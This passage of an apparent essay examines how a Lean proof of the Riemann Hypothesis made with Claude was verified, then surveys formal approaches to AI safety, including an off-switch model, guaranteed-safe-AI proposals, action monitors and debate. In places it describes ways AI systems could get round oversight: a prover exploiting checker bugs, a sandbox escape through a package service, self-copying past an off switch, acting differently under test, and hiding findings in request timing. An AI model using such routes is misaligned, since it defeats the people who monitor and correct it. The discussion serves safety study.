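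Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote this definition. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had presented it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, along with a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Their work matters here because a function named `riemannZeta` could still be defined incorrectly. Mathlib contains proofs that this function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so the two theorems establish which function `riemannZeta` is. According to Maier, members of the Lean community also read the definitions and found that they express the classical hypothesis.

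A reader who still distrusts the definition of zeta can look at a consequence of the theorem. One is Robin's inequality, which is that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. For 5,040 itself, the sum is 19,344, slightly over the limit of about 19,237. Mathematicians have long known that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive the inequality in Lean. It involves no complex numbers and no zeta function, so its formal version is much easier to check. If someone had weakened the definition of zeta, the derivation would very probably have failed.

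The archive has four more headline theorems, which extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Alpöge calls this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians often use that name for a claim about much wider families of functions. His note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also says he expects the method to prove a further extension "with more time", but no Lean theorem supports that claim.

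### Does the code compile?

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error and kept a public log of his checks. Simon DeDeo, who had written about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, then compiled them. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors either.

The verifiers also confirmed that the archive's copy of Mathlib was identical, byte for byte, to the official one. An altered library could have redefined zeta without changing the theorem's text. They then rebuilt everything in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine. The second build produced exactly the same exported proof as the first, which makes it less likely that code in the archive had interfered with its own compilation.

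Alpöge wrote of the archive, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The garbage is no reason to doubt the theorem, since the kernel accepts even an unnecessary lemma only if its proof is valid. Some of the code's tactics deserve more suspicion because they skip checks that Lean normally makes before passing a term to the kernel. Skipping them is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard for those parts, so the answer to Buzzard's last question matters more than usual.

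### Does it prove that statement?

A text search of the archive found no `sorry` and no new axioms, and Lean listed only the usual three axioms for each of the five headline theorems.

Two separate tools, Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that the theorems Alpöge proved were the ones in a trusted reference file. This rules out tricks with altered notation.

However, on the morning of 22 November, Comparator had not finished its official run on the main proof, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The proof had passed the comparison, but Comparator was still checking it with its kernels. By then Comparator had finished its run on a proof of Robin's inequality that depends on Alpöge's proof. Someone who accepts that Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis therefore already had the answer that the unfinished run was meant to supply.

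### Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

By that morning several kernels had reached a verdict. The running times come from Sutherland's log, as HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports them.

| Check | Status on the morning of 22 November |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Nanoda | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Con-leche | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
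| Con-ron | Accepted |
| Lean4Lean | Accepted, after five modules needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| Lean's kernel on the full export, in default and "paranoid" modes | Still running |
| Kernel stages of the official Comparator run | Still running |

The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement on 21 November, without waiting for the checks in the last two rows. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct (quoted in Mint, 2026). They listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers and said that the checks used an inert export. Lean's kernel had accepted every module, but its run over the full export was still going.

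The statement claimed slightly more than the record showed at the time, but the missing runs would have added little. Lean's kernel had already checked all the modules, and other kernels had already accepted the exported data. A rejection in one of the late runs would have been alarming, but someone would have had to explain why all the others had passed.

The Collatz "disproof" in July passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, which is a reason not to rely on the number of approvals alone. Such an exploit would also be easy to hide in an archive of 17 million uncommented lines, and the prover that wrote this archive was more capable than those available in July. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is roughly right once people have agreed on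 the statement, but if the prover had searched for such bugs, the proof would not have to hit one in every checker by chance.

Con-leche and con-ron make an exploit much harder. According to the joint statement, both come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those formal proofs have the same limits as any proof about a checker, but an exploit would have had to get past both checkers as well as three kernels with different code.

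Nearly all experts already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, which makes it unlikely that the theorem is false but is weaker evidence that the proof is valid. A prover rewarded for passing the kernel could exploit a bug just as easily whether the theorem is true or false, and the proof would be worthless either way. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero", and his own log supports that view better than the experts' belief does.

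### The short version

Within days, people began to shorten the archive. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team had compressed it to about 76,000 lines and said the result was correct. That is less than half a percent of the original, and fewer lines than the Liquid Tensor Experiment took.

A shorter version has to pass Buzzard's four tests again, because deleting or rewriting code can change what it proves. If it passes, it strengthens the case against a hidden exploit. People who suspect that the proof depends on a strange construction would have 76,000 lines to search instead of 17 million, and an exploit in the code that the team removed would not affect the shorter proof.

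Compressing the proof also makes it easier to understand, though 76,000 lines of Lean are still far from an explanation. Alpöge had expected the argument to become much simpler. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that mathematicians working together could probably produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000 (reported in Japanese in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*).

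### A proof by hand, posted the same day

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on the same problem for almost twelve years without using AI. His 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, aims to prove a more general result than Alpöge's, covering the larger family of Hecke L-functions. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his doctoral supervisor, had been reading the draft for months, and they planned another year of work before announcing anything.

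Alpöge's note ended that plan. Within hours Ravi Vakil, also of Stanford, posted the draft on his blog and asked other mathematicians to examine it. About eight hours later, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Vakil added that several people, using various AI models, had found problems in the proof and written to him about them. He gave no details and declined to judge whether the overall strategy was sound.

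The draft was visibly unfinished. On page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, and he said the draft was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". Conrad nevertheless told The New York Times that the proof was credible and had no major gaps, according to the report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*

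The two cases are not a fair contest between human and machine proof, because one side had to publish a year early, but they do show how differently doubts get resolved. A specialist who had spent months with Masullo's manuscript thought it had no major gaps, while readers with AI models thought they had found problems within a working day. Both opinions rest on reading, and neither settles whether the proof is correct. Somebody has to go through each reported problem and decide whether it is real, whether Masullo can repair it, and whether the repair affects later parts of the proof.

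Strangers with no special knowledge of the argument reached a firm answer about Alpöge's archive in two days. Even with an excellent prover, they could not have done the same for Masullo until he wrote down the theorems missing from page 522.

### Accepting a result before anyone understands it

Hindustan Times observes that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people that a theorem was true and explaining why it was true were the same activity. A reader had to follow a proof to check it. In this case, people could be convinced that the theorem was true without any explanation of why.

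On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao of UCLA ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof that an ideal fluid can form a singularity ranked highest, followed by Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes paper, which was readable but incomplete. The Lean-only proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ranked lowest. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he is right, much of what they hoped to gain from a proof still has to be extracted from the code.

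James Maynard of Oxford, who won a Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers, was 98 or 99% certain of the result on the first day, before most of the checks had finished. He added that people need to be careful that a Lean proof proves what they wanted it to prove. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that he later told the BBC the news was exciting but people did not yet fully understand the proof.

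Others objected to the way Alpöge had released it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found the four-page note messy and thought a better explanation should have come first, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. Eugenia Cheng denied that the proof was mathematics at all, and compared calling it mathematics to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter and calling that mountaineering.

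None of these objections is a reason to think the theorem is false. Waiting for an explanation might have been more polite, and it would have given Alpöge time to tidy the code, but it wouldn't have made the kernels' checks stronger evidence. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that a proof nobody reads could be accepted only on faith. People accepted this proof after rebuilding it, comparing its statement with an older one and running it through several checkers. This was a social process, although nobody in it had to understand number theory at Alpöge's level.

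The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules still require general acceptance by mathematicians, along with publication and a wait of at least two years. There is no paper to publish yet, so the prize can't be awarded before the end of 2028. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said in early December that the rules dated from before modern AI and that the institute hadn't decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

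How much the missing explanation matters depends on what people want to do with the theorem. Hundreds of papers prove results by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding any of Alpöge's code, because those results only require the hypothesis to be true. Engineers with a machine-checked theorem about a safe AI design would need more, because they would have to build a system that meets the theorem's conditions and keep it that way through years of changes. Without an explanation, they could still read the conditions, but they would have little idea which ones could fail slightly without causing harm.

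## Stating an AI safety claim as a theorem

Unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, the claim "this design never disables its off switch" has no agreed mathematical statement. Before trying to prove it, people have to define the design, what can happen to it and what counts as disabling the switch. A safety theorem therefore needs a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a specification of what must never happen. The proof shows that everything the model allows meets the specification.

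### An off switch with six states

Suppose that an AI agent can be idle, working or off, and that its off switch can be connected or disconnected. That makes six possible states. Five kinds of event can change the state:

```
inductive Mode where | idle | working | off

structure State where
  mode : Mode
  connected : Bool

inductive Step : State → State → Prop
  | start (c : Bool)   : Step ⟨.idle, c⟩ ⟨.working, c⟩
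  | finish (c : Bool)  : Step ⟨.working, c⟩ ⟨.idle, c⟩
  | press (m : Mode)   : Step ⟨m, true⟩ ⟨.off, true⟩
  | service (c : Bool) : Step ⟨.off, c⟩ ⟨.off, !c⟩
  | restart            : Step ⟨.off, true⟩ ⟨.idle, true⟩
```

`Step s t` means a single event can take the system from state s to state t. Pressing the switch turns the agent off if the switch is connected. A technician can connect or disconnect the switch (`service`) only while the agent is off, and the agent restarts only if the switch is connected. The model lists what could happen without predicting when anyone will press the switch or whether a technician will ever come, so the proof has to cover every possibility.

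The specification is that the agent never runs with a disconnected switch. In other words, in every state the system reaches, the agent is off or the switch is connected:

```
def Safe (s : State) : Prop := s.mode = .off ∨ s.connected = true
```

Nobody can check every possible history one by one, because a history can be of any length. The proof instead uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no event can destroy. In this example the specification is itself an invariant, and there are only five events to check:

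| Event | Why `Safe` still holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| `start` | The agent was idle, so the switch was connected, and this event leaves it alone |
| `finish` | The agent was working, so the switch was connected, and this event leaves it alone |
| `press` | The agent is now off |
| `service` | The agent is still off |
| `restart` | This event requires a connected switch |

Lean can do this check in one line, and a second theorem extends it to every history that begins with an idle agent and a connected switch:

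```
theorem step_safe (s t : State) (h : Safe s) (st : Step s t) : Safe t := by
  cases st <;> simp_all [Safe]

inductive Reachable : State → Prop
  | init : Reachable ⟨.idle, true⟩
  | next (s t : State) : Reachable s → Step s t → Reachable t

theorem never_disabled (s : State) (h : Reachable s) : Safe s := by
  induction h with
  | init => simp [Safe]
  | next s t _ st ih => exact step_safe s t ih st
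```

Proofs about larger systems usually need an invariant stronger than the specification. If the restart event read a stored record of the switch's position instead of the switch itself, the proof would also have to show that the record always matches the switch.

### An action the model left out

Now suppose that the engineers let the agent install software updates while it is working, and that one update resets the controller behind the switch. The model would need a sixth event:

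```
  | update : Step ⟨.working, true⟩ ⟨.working, false⟩
```

With this line added, `step_safe` is false and Lean rejects its proof. If nobody adds the line, the original theorem remains valid and every checker will accept it, even though the real agent's switch doesn't work. Someone who reads only the Lean file won't notice the problem, because the file is a sensible description of a slightly different machine.

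That omission takes one line to repair, but a model whose states leave something out is harder to repair. If the agent copies itself to another computer, the original can be off while the copy keeps working. The model records only one agent's mode, so this situation counts as safe. Someone has to compare the model with the real computers and network to notice the problem.

The July 2026 escape that preceded the attack on Hugging Face involved a similar omission. As Kang and Kim describe it, OpenAI's sandbox tests treated the package service as a channel for fetching software. The deployed service could also be made to send requests to other machines. They point out that a proof that the sandbox was safe as modelled in the tests would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

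### Safety covers every step, and a proof is finite

The Greek letters in the title of Kang and Kim's paper stand for two forms of statement. A Π₁ ("pi-one") statement is a claim that every case passes a check that a computer can carry out. Safety has this form because it means that no input leads to a violation after any number of steps. A Σ₁ ("sigma-one") statement is a claim that at least one case passes such a check. "This theorem has a proof" and "this program has an exploitable flaw" both have this form.

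A single example is enough to prove a Σ₁ statement. For instance, an attacker can demonstrate an exploit, and a prover can have a kernel check a proof it has found. The defender wants to prove a Π₁ statement, which one counterexample can refute but no finite list of successful tests can prove. With the invariant, the proof about the off switch covers histories of any length in a few lines, because it reasons about one arbitrary event at a time.

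Turing's result about the halting problem implies that no method can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. But it doesn't stop people from proving that a particular program is safe, especially if they designed the program to make the proof easy. Kang and Kim therefore recommend that engineers design a system containing an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before they deploy it, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

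Turing's limit still applies when the AI tester is more capable. Kang and Kim prove that if an AI system proposes attacks, a program checks them, and the search stops after a computable number of attempts, the search will miss flaws in infinitely many unsafe programs. The proof doesn't show how often this will happen in practice, and a better tester will still find more flaws. In mathematics, a failed proof search wastes some computing time, but a defender whose tester finds nothing may go ahead and rely on the system.

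A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all, as with the six states of the off switch. But the number doubles with every bit of memory, and 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Proofs about models and claims about machines

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that nobody can prove how a physical computer will behave. A proof shows what follows from definitions and axioms. An abstract machine follows its rules by definition, so mathematicians can prove with certainty what a program does on it. The parts of a physical machine may not follow those rules, and only observation can show whether they do. The claim that a program will work when someone runs it is therefore always partly empirical.

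Fetzer's article angered computer scientists, some of whom thought he was attacking a claim nobody made. His distinction is correct, but the proof is still useful. If the agent in the example is found running with a disconnected switch, the theorem narrows the possible causes to three. Either the starting state was wrong, or something happened that isn't one of the five events, or one of those events didn't work as described.

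Pollack acknowledged a similar gap when he conceded that trusting a proof checker means trusting the computer that runs it. The gap between the model and the deployed system matters more for an AI safety claim, because an adversary, possibly the AI itself, may search for places where the two differ.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The best-known research programme in this area tries to make the gap between model and world explicit and to put a number on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

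- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows how far the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be either a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can establish that the system or its outputs meet the specification.

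Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough to establish that an AI system is safe. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. The rate may rise if other drivers learn that such cars always give way and start driving more aggressively around them. A deceptive AI system could also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

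They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator that is an unexplained neural network ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix these levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

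People are too complicated to predict accurately with a model that anyone could understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The off-switch model treats the technician this way. The approach is cautious, but a model that lets people do almost anything may leave no useful property to prove.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, this lower bound is only about 37%. A 99% guarantee over the same number of steps needs an ε of about 1 in a million. Someone also has to justify the value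 of ε, which is difficult if the AI system tends to steer towards situations where the model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues' strongest reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

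### The stronger proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose using formal proofs to govern powerful AI everywhere. They rely mainly on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will meet certain specifications. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for much more modest properties. Tegmark and Omohundro want manufacturers to build processors that run only programs with such a proof. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories would also act only after secure hardware had checked a proof that the action was permitted.

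In this scheme, AI systems discover useful algorithms, and people decide on the specification with AI assistance. AI may write "the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Researchers would instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated process extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example, and it is very far from extracting everything a language model has learned.

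Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and that a powerful AI may well find it.

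This is correct for a full description of a finite machine, because a proof could go through every state. But such a proof might be far too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one is not evidence of a flaw, and a system can be safe in practice without a usable proof. If the description is incomplete, the lack of a proof shows only that a violation is compatible with what the description includes, and the violation may be impossible in the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro have a better case for the narrower claim that only a proof can give people very high confidence against a much cleverer adversary, though that confidence applies only to the model.

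### How much of the world can people model?

Critics of these proposals accept that proofs about software are useful but doubt that they can provide guarantees about the physical world. They cite NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified part of the computer system that helped it land. This ruled out certain design errors, but it did not cover dust, a short circuit or the landing as a whole. If a Mars mission has a 50% chance of failure and software accounts for a fifth of that risk, which is roughly in line with past missions, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure to 40%.

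Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that don't operate without a proof of safety. One way to get such a proof would be to predict what any DNA sequence could do to a human body. According to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022 one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified bacterium. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated than that bacterium.

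Supporters reply that the machine can avoid having to predict anything by refusing to make a sequence unless an official committee has approved it with a cryptographic signature. Engineers can then try to prove that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. This theorem is far easier to prove, but it doesn't show that the signed sequences are harmless. The committee has to judge that, and its members may have to rely on the same persuasive arguments as before.

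A customer who receives a machine and a proof also can't easily tell whether the proof describes that machine. The customer would have to inspect the circuits for defects and hidden additions, which people who use a chatbot over the internet can't do. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, but they list a formal theory of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

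*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. For most AI systems this is a minor concern, because an undocumented network connection is far more likely to cause a failure than new physics.

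Some critics also expected AI to become good at formal verification only when it was too late to help. This objection has partly weakened, because by 2026 AI systems could produce formal proofs millions of lines long, and a shortage of proof-writing labour is no longer the main obstacle. There has been no comparable advance in building accurate models of people, economies or cells. The proposals are therefore most convincing where engineers control every way a system can act, as with spending limits, access permissions and network connections.

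### Safety theorems that Lean has checked

A recent example concerns AI agents that look for security flaws. These agents have to attack the systems they test, so a rule against all attacks would make them useless. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a contract that sets out which targets are in scope, which actions the operator allows or forbids, how much of each resource the agent may use, and where it may send its findings. A monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks any that would break the contract.

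In the running example, a client lets an agent test the subdomains of example.com with at most 10,000 web requests, which may read pages but not submit data. A page on the client's site redirects the agent to another company's server, and the monitor stops it from going there. Another page contains hidden instructions to send all findings to an attacker's site, and the monitor blocks that too. The theorem covers every possible agent, so it applies whether the agent was fooled or was malicious from the start.

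Lean has checked the core theorems, which assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the monitor receives a correct description of it. An engineer can easily break this assumption by putting the monitor in the wrong place. For example, a monitor inside the operating system can see which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether a request reads a page or submits data. The theorems also don't cover findings that an agent hides inside a permitted request or signals through the timing of its requests. They generalize the theorem about the spending monitor and, like it, depend on how people install the monitor.

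Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, has used Lean to formalize a result about a later version of debate. One debater, Alice, works through a long computation in which some steps are questions for a human judge. At each step she states the probability that the judge would say yes. The protocol collects real human answers only if her opponent, Bob, challenges one of these probabilities, and it uses the answers to decide who is right. The theorem shows that an honest player on either side will usually secure the right outcome, whatever the other does. The number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

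This result assumes that small errors in the stated probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer, and that an honest player can carry out the whole computation. The second assumption is how it avoids the obfuscated arguments that defeated Barnes and Christiano's debaters. Lean's check shows that the protocol works under these conditions, but not that training will produce honest players or that a question about friendliness theory can be broken into suitable steps.

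Verified software provides evidence about how such theorems hold up under attack. Ten AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in which Claude attacked the library with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the program with a 156-byte file whose header listed an enormous data size. No theorems covered the code that read the header. Claude also found a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on and which the proofs did not cover.

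### Proofs about neural networks

None of these theorems describes the inside of a trained AI model. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks directly, although so far only for networks far smaller than a modern language model. A typical unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0. Consider a network with two such units and the output

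max(0, x + y) − max(0, x − y),

where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. Someone wants to prove that the output is never negative. A quick method is to bound each unit separately. The first lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so the output is at least −1, which isn't good enough. A closer look shows that neither sum can be negative for these inputs, so both units simply pass on their sums. The output is then (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which is never negative.

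Verification tools combine both methods. They calculate rough bounds, and if those are too loose, they split the problem according to which units are switched on. With 300 units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the tools need good bounds to rule out most of them at once. In 2017 the tool Reluplex proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units. One property was that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

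Later tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. They usually prove that small changes to one image can't change its label. The largest language models have around a trillion parameters or more. Even if the tools could handle that many, someone would still have to write a formula for "this answer is deceptive". The collision-avoidance networks didn't pose this problem, because distance and speed are already numbers.

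### An oracle that may only report that a proof exists

Most of these proposals let an AI system give people something complicated, such as a program or a design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, has described a much more restricted system, the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. People give the oracle a formal statement, and it searches for a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. If it finds one, a trusted checker inside the enclosure verifies the proof and then discards it. The only thing that leaves the enclosure is the message that the statement has a proof.

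Nobody reads this oracle's reasoning, so it can't flatter, threaten or mislead anyone with words, as an ordinary oracle could. It also can't make a false claim unless the checker has a fault. It can still influence people a little by choosing when to stay silent about theorems it could prove. With 20 provable statements, it can produce about a million different patterns of answers and silences. That is far fewer than the number of possible messages in two hundred pages of text, and people can reduce it further by asking fewer questions.

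Yudkowsky himself objects that nobody knows what to ask such an oracle that would make the arrival of powerful AI go well. The oracle could settle a famous conjecture if it found a proof, and it could confirm that a spending monitor never exceeds its budget or that a given design meets a given specification. But people would have to supply the design, the model of its surroundings and the specification, and the researchers went to their oracle because they didn't have these.

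The researchers could try to extract a design from the oracle one bit at a time, by asking whether any provably acceptable design begins with 1, then whether any begins with 11, and so on. If only one design met the specification, the oracle could only reveal it or stay silent. If many did, it could steer the researchers towards the one it preferred by choosing when to stay silent. The machine they then built could contain anything the specification had failed to rule out.

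## Parts of friendliness theory that resist formalization

A theory of friendliness would have to settle what an AI should aim for and how that aim connects to things in the world. It would also have to describe how the AI makes choices, and show that the AI will keep its aim when it builds something more capable than itself. Mathematicians can write formal statements about all of these and have already proved a few, but each proof leaves at least one claim that readers have to accept on other grounds.

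### What is valuable

A specification of good outcomes needs a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. Programmers could try to list what people value, but any list would leave things out, and people are often mistaken about what they want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI should instead work out what people would wish for if they had more knowledge, thought more quickly, had become better people by their own standards and had developed further together. (He joked that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. A later note adds that it took two days.)

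LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should hand him box B. For humanity as a whole, according to the same page, the AI would predict what idealized versions of people want, and the wishes that converge would determine its utility function.

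A formal version would need four definitions:

- whose wishes count
- how to turn a person into a better-informed version of the same person
- how to tell what that version wants
- how to combine the wishes of different people

Someone could write all four definitions in Lean, even if no computer could run them, and Lean's kernel could check a proof that some design maximizes the resulting function. With four different definitions, there might be an equally valid proof for a different design.

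Yudkowsky's condition that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish does not settle the second definition, because more than one method can meet it. Suppose that one method gives everybody years of scientific training and another gives them years of religious study. If each produces people who approve of the method that shaped them, both meet the condition, though they may lead to opposite wishes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that people's concerns differ enormously between eras. It compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a certain mathematical pattern will die out. Enough extra knowledge might turn the hunter-gatherer's wishes into something like the computer scientist's, and it is unclear whether they would still be his own.

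Combining wishes is also difficult. Suppose three people rank three futures as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, and researchers have since checked his theorem in Isabelle. A designer therefore has to give up one of the conditions, and Arrow's theorem doesn't determine which. An AI that acted only on wishes everybody shares would avoid the problem, but might have almost nothing to do.

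In assistance games, a later approach associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns by watching. Abram Demski, who works on mathematical theories of agents, notes in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that the standard version assumes people know their own values. It also needs a theory of human error. If Fred reaches for box A, he may want the diamond and wrongly believe it is there, or he may simply like box A.

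*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) defines an AI with aligned preferences in Lean. Outcomes may be uncertain, so the definition ranks lotteries, which give a probability to each possible outcome. It leaves a relation for human preferences and a property called `isCatastrophic` for the user to define.

The rest of the definition also has faults. One condition, labelled as avoiding catastrophes, requires that for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, the AI ranks some lottery at least as high. That can be the same lottery, so an AI that likes catastrophes best meets the condition. Another condition should make the AI respect clear human preferences. It appears as `defer` in this theorem, where `human q p` means that people rank q at least as high as p, and `ai` works the same way:

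```
theorem backwards {L : Type} (human ai : L → L → Prop)
    (trans : ∀ a b c, human a b → human b c → human a c)
    (defer : ∀ p q, (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → ai p q)
    (p q : L) (h : human q p) : ai p q :=
  defer p q (fun r hr => trans q p r h hr)
```

Under Li's definition, if people's preferences are consistent and they rank q at least as high as p, the AI has to rank p at least as high as q. This condition works as intended only if the human preference relation runs in the opposite direction from the AI's, and nothing in the definition indicates that it does.

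An auditor can find and repair such mistakes, but someone still has to fill in the blanks and persuade readers that the resulting function ranks outcomes as people would want on reflection.

### What the words refer to

Suppose people agree that an AI must not harm hospital patients. The AI has to connect "harm" to something in its model of the world, and an AI that learns will revise that model. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model is built from. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the part of an AI's ontology that corresponds to a human word.

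Suppose the AI's first model has a variable `harmed` for each patient, which it learns from injury reports. Later it develops a much more detailed model, which includes the patients' bodies and the database that stores the reports. The old variable could now be translated as damage to a patient's body or as an entry in the database. If past reports were accurate, both translations fit all the data. But once the AI can edit the database, the choice of translation matters, because deleting an entry would count as preventing harm under the second.

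The original specification applies to states of the old model, so someone has to supply a translation from new states to old ones. If past data leaves a yes-or-no answer open in 20 kinds of new situation, about a million translations fit the data. A proof that the AI keeps `harmed` false can be valid under any of them. The term "human" has the same problem. A definition based on DNA would include cells growing in a laboratory dish, but exclude a person's mind running on a computer, if that ever becomes possible.

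Formal work on AI that serves several people usually avoids this problem by assumption. Demski's example is Andrew Critch's negotiable reinforcement learning, which has a theorem about policies that can't be improved for one person without making things worse for another. The theorem assumes that the people and the AI describe the world in the same terms, and that their beliefs and values are known.

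Demski wants to model where an ontology comes from. One of his ideas treats beliefs as prices in a market, where new stocks appear when new concepts do. In 2024 he described his ideas as "murky and speculative". He was more hopeful in *Understanding trust project update* (January 2026), mainly because of Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a mathematical theory of concepts. He thinks researchers may soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) in a way that survives a change of ontology. Until they succeed, a reader has to be persuaded that some part of the AI's current model is what people mean by harm.

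### Which axioms of choice to accept

Many arguments about advanced AI assume that it will maximize expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification in 1944. Their theorem applies to an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

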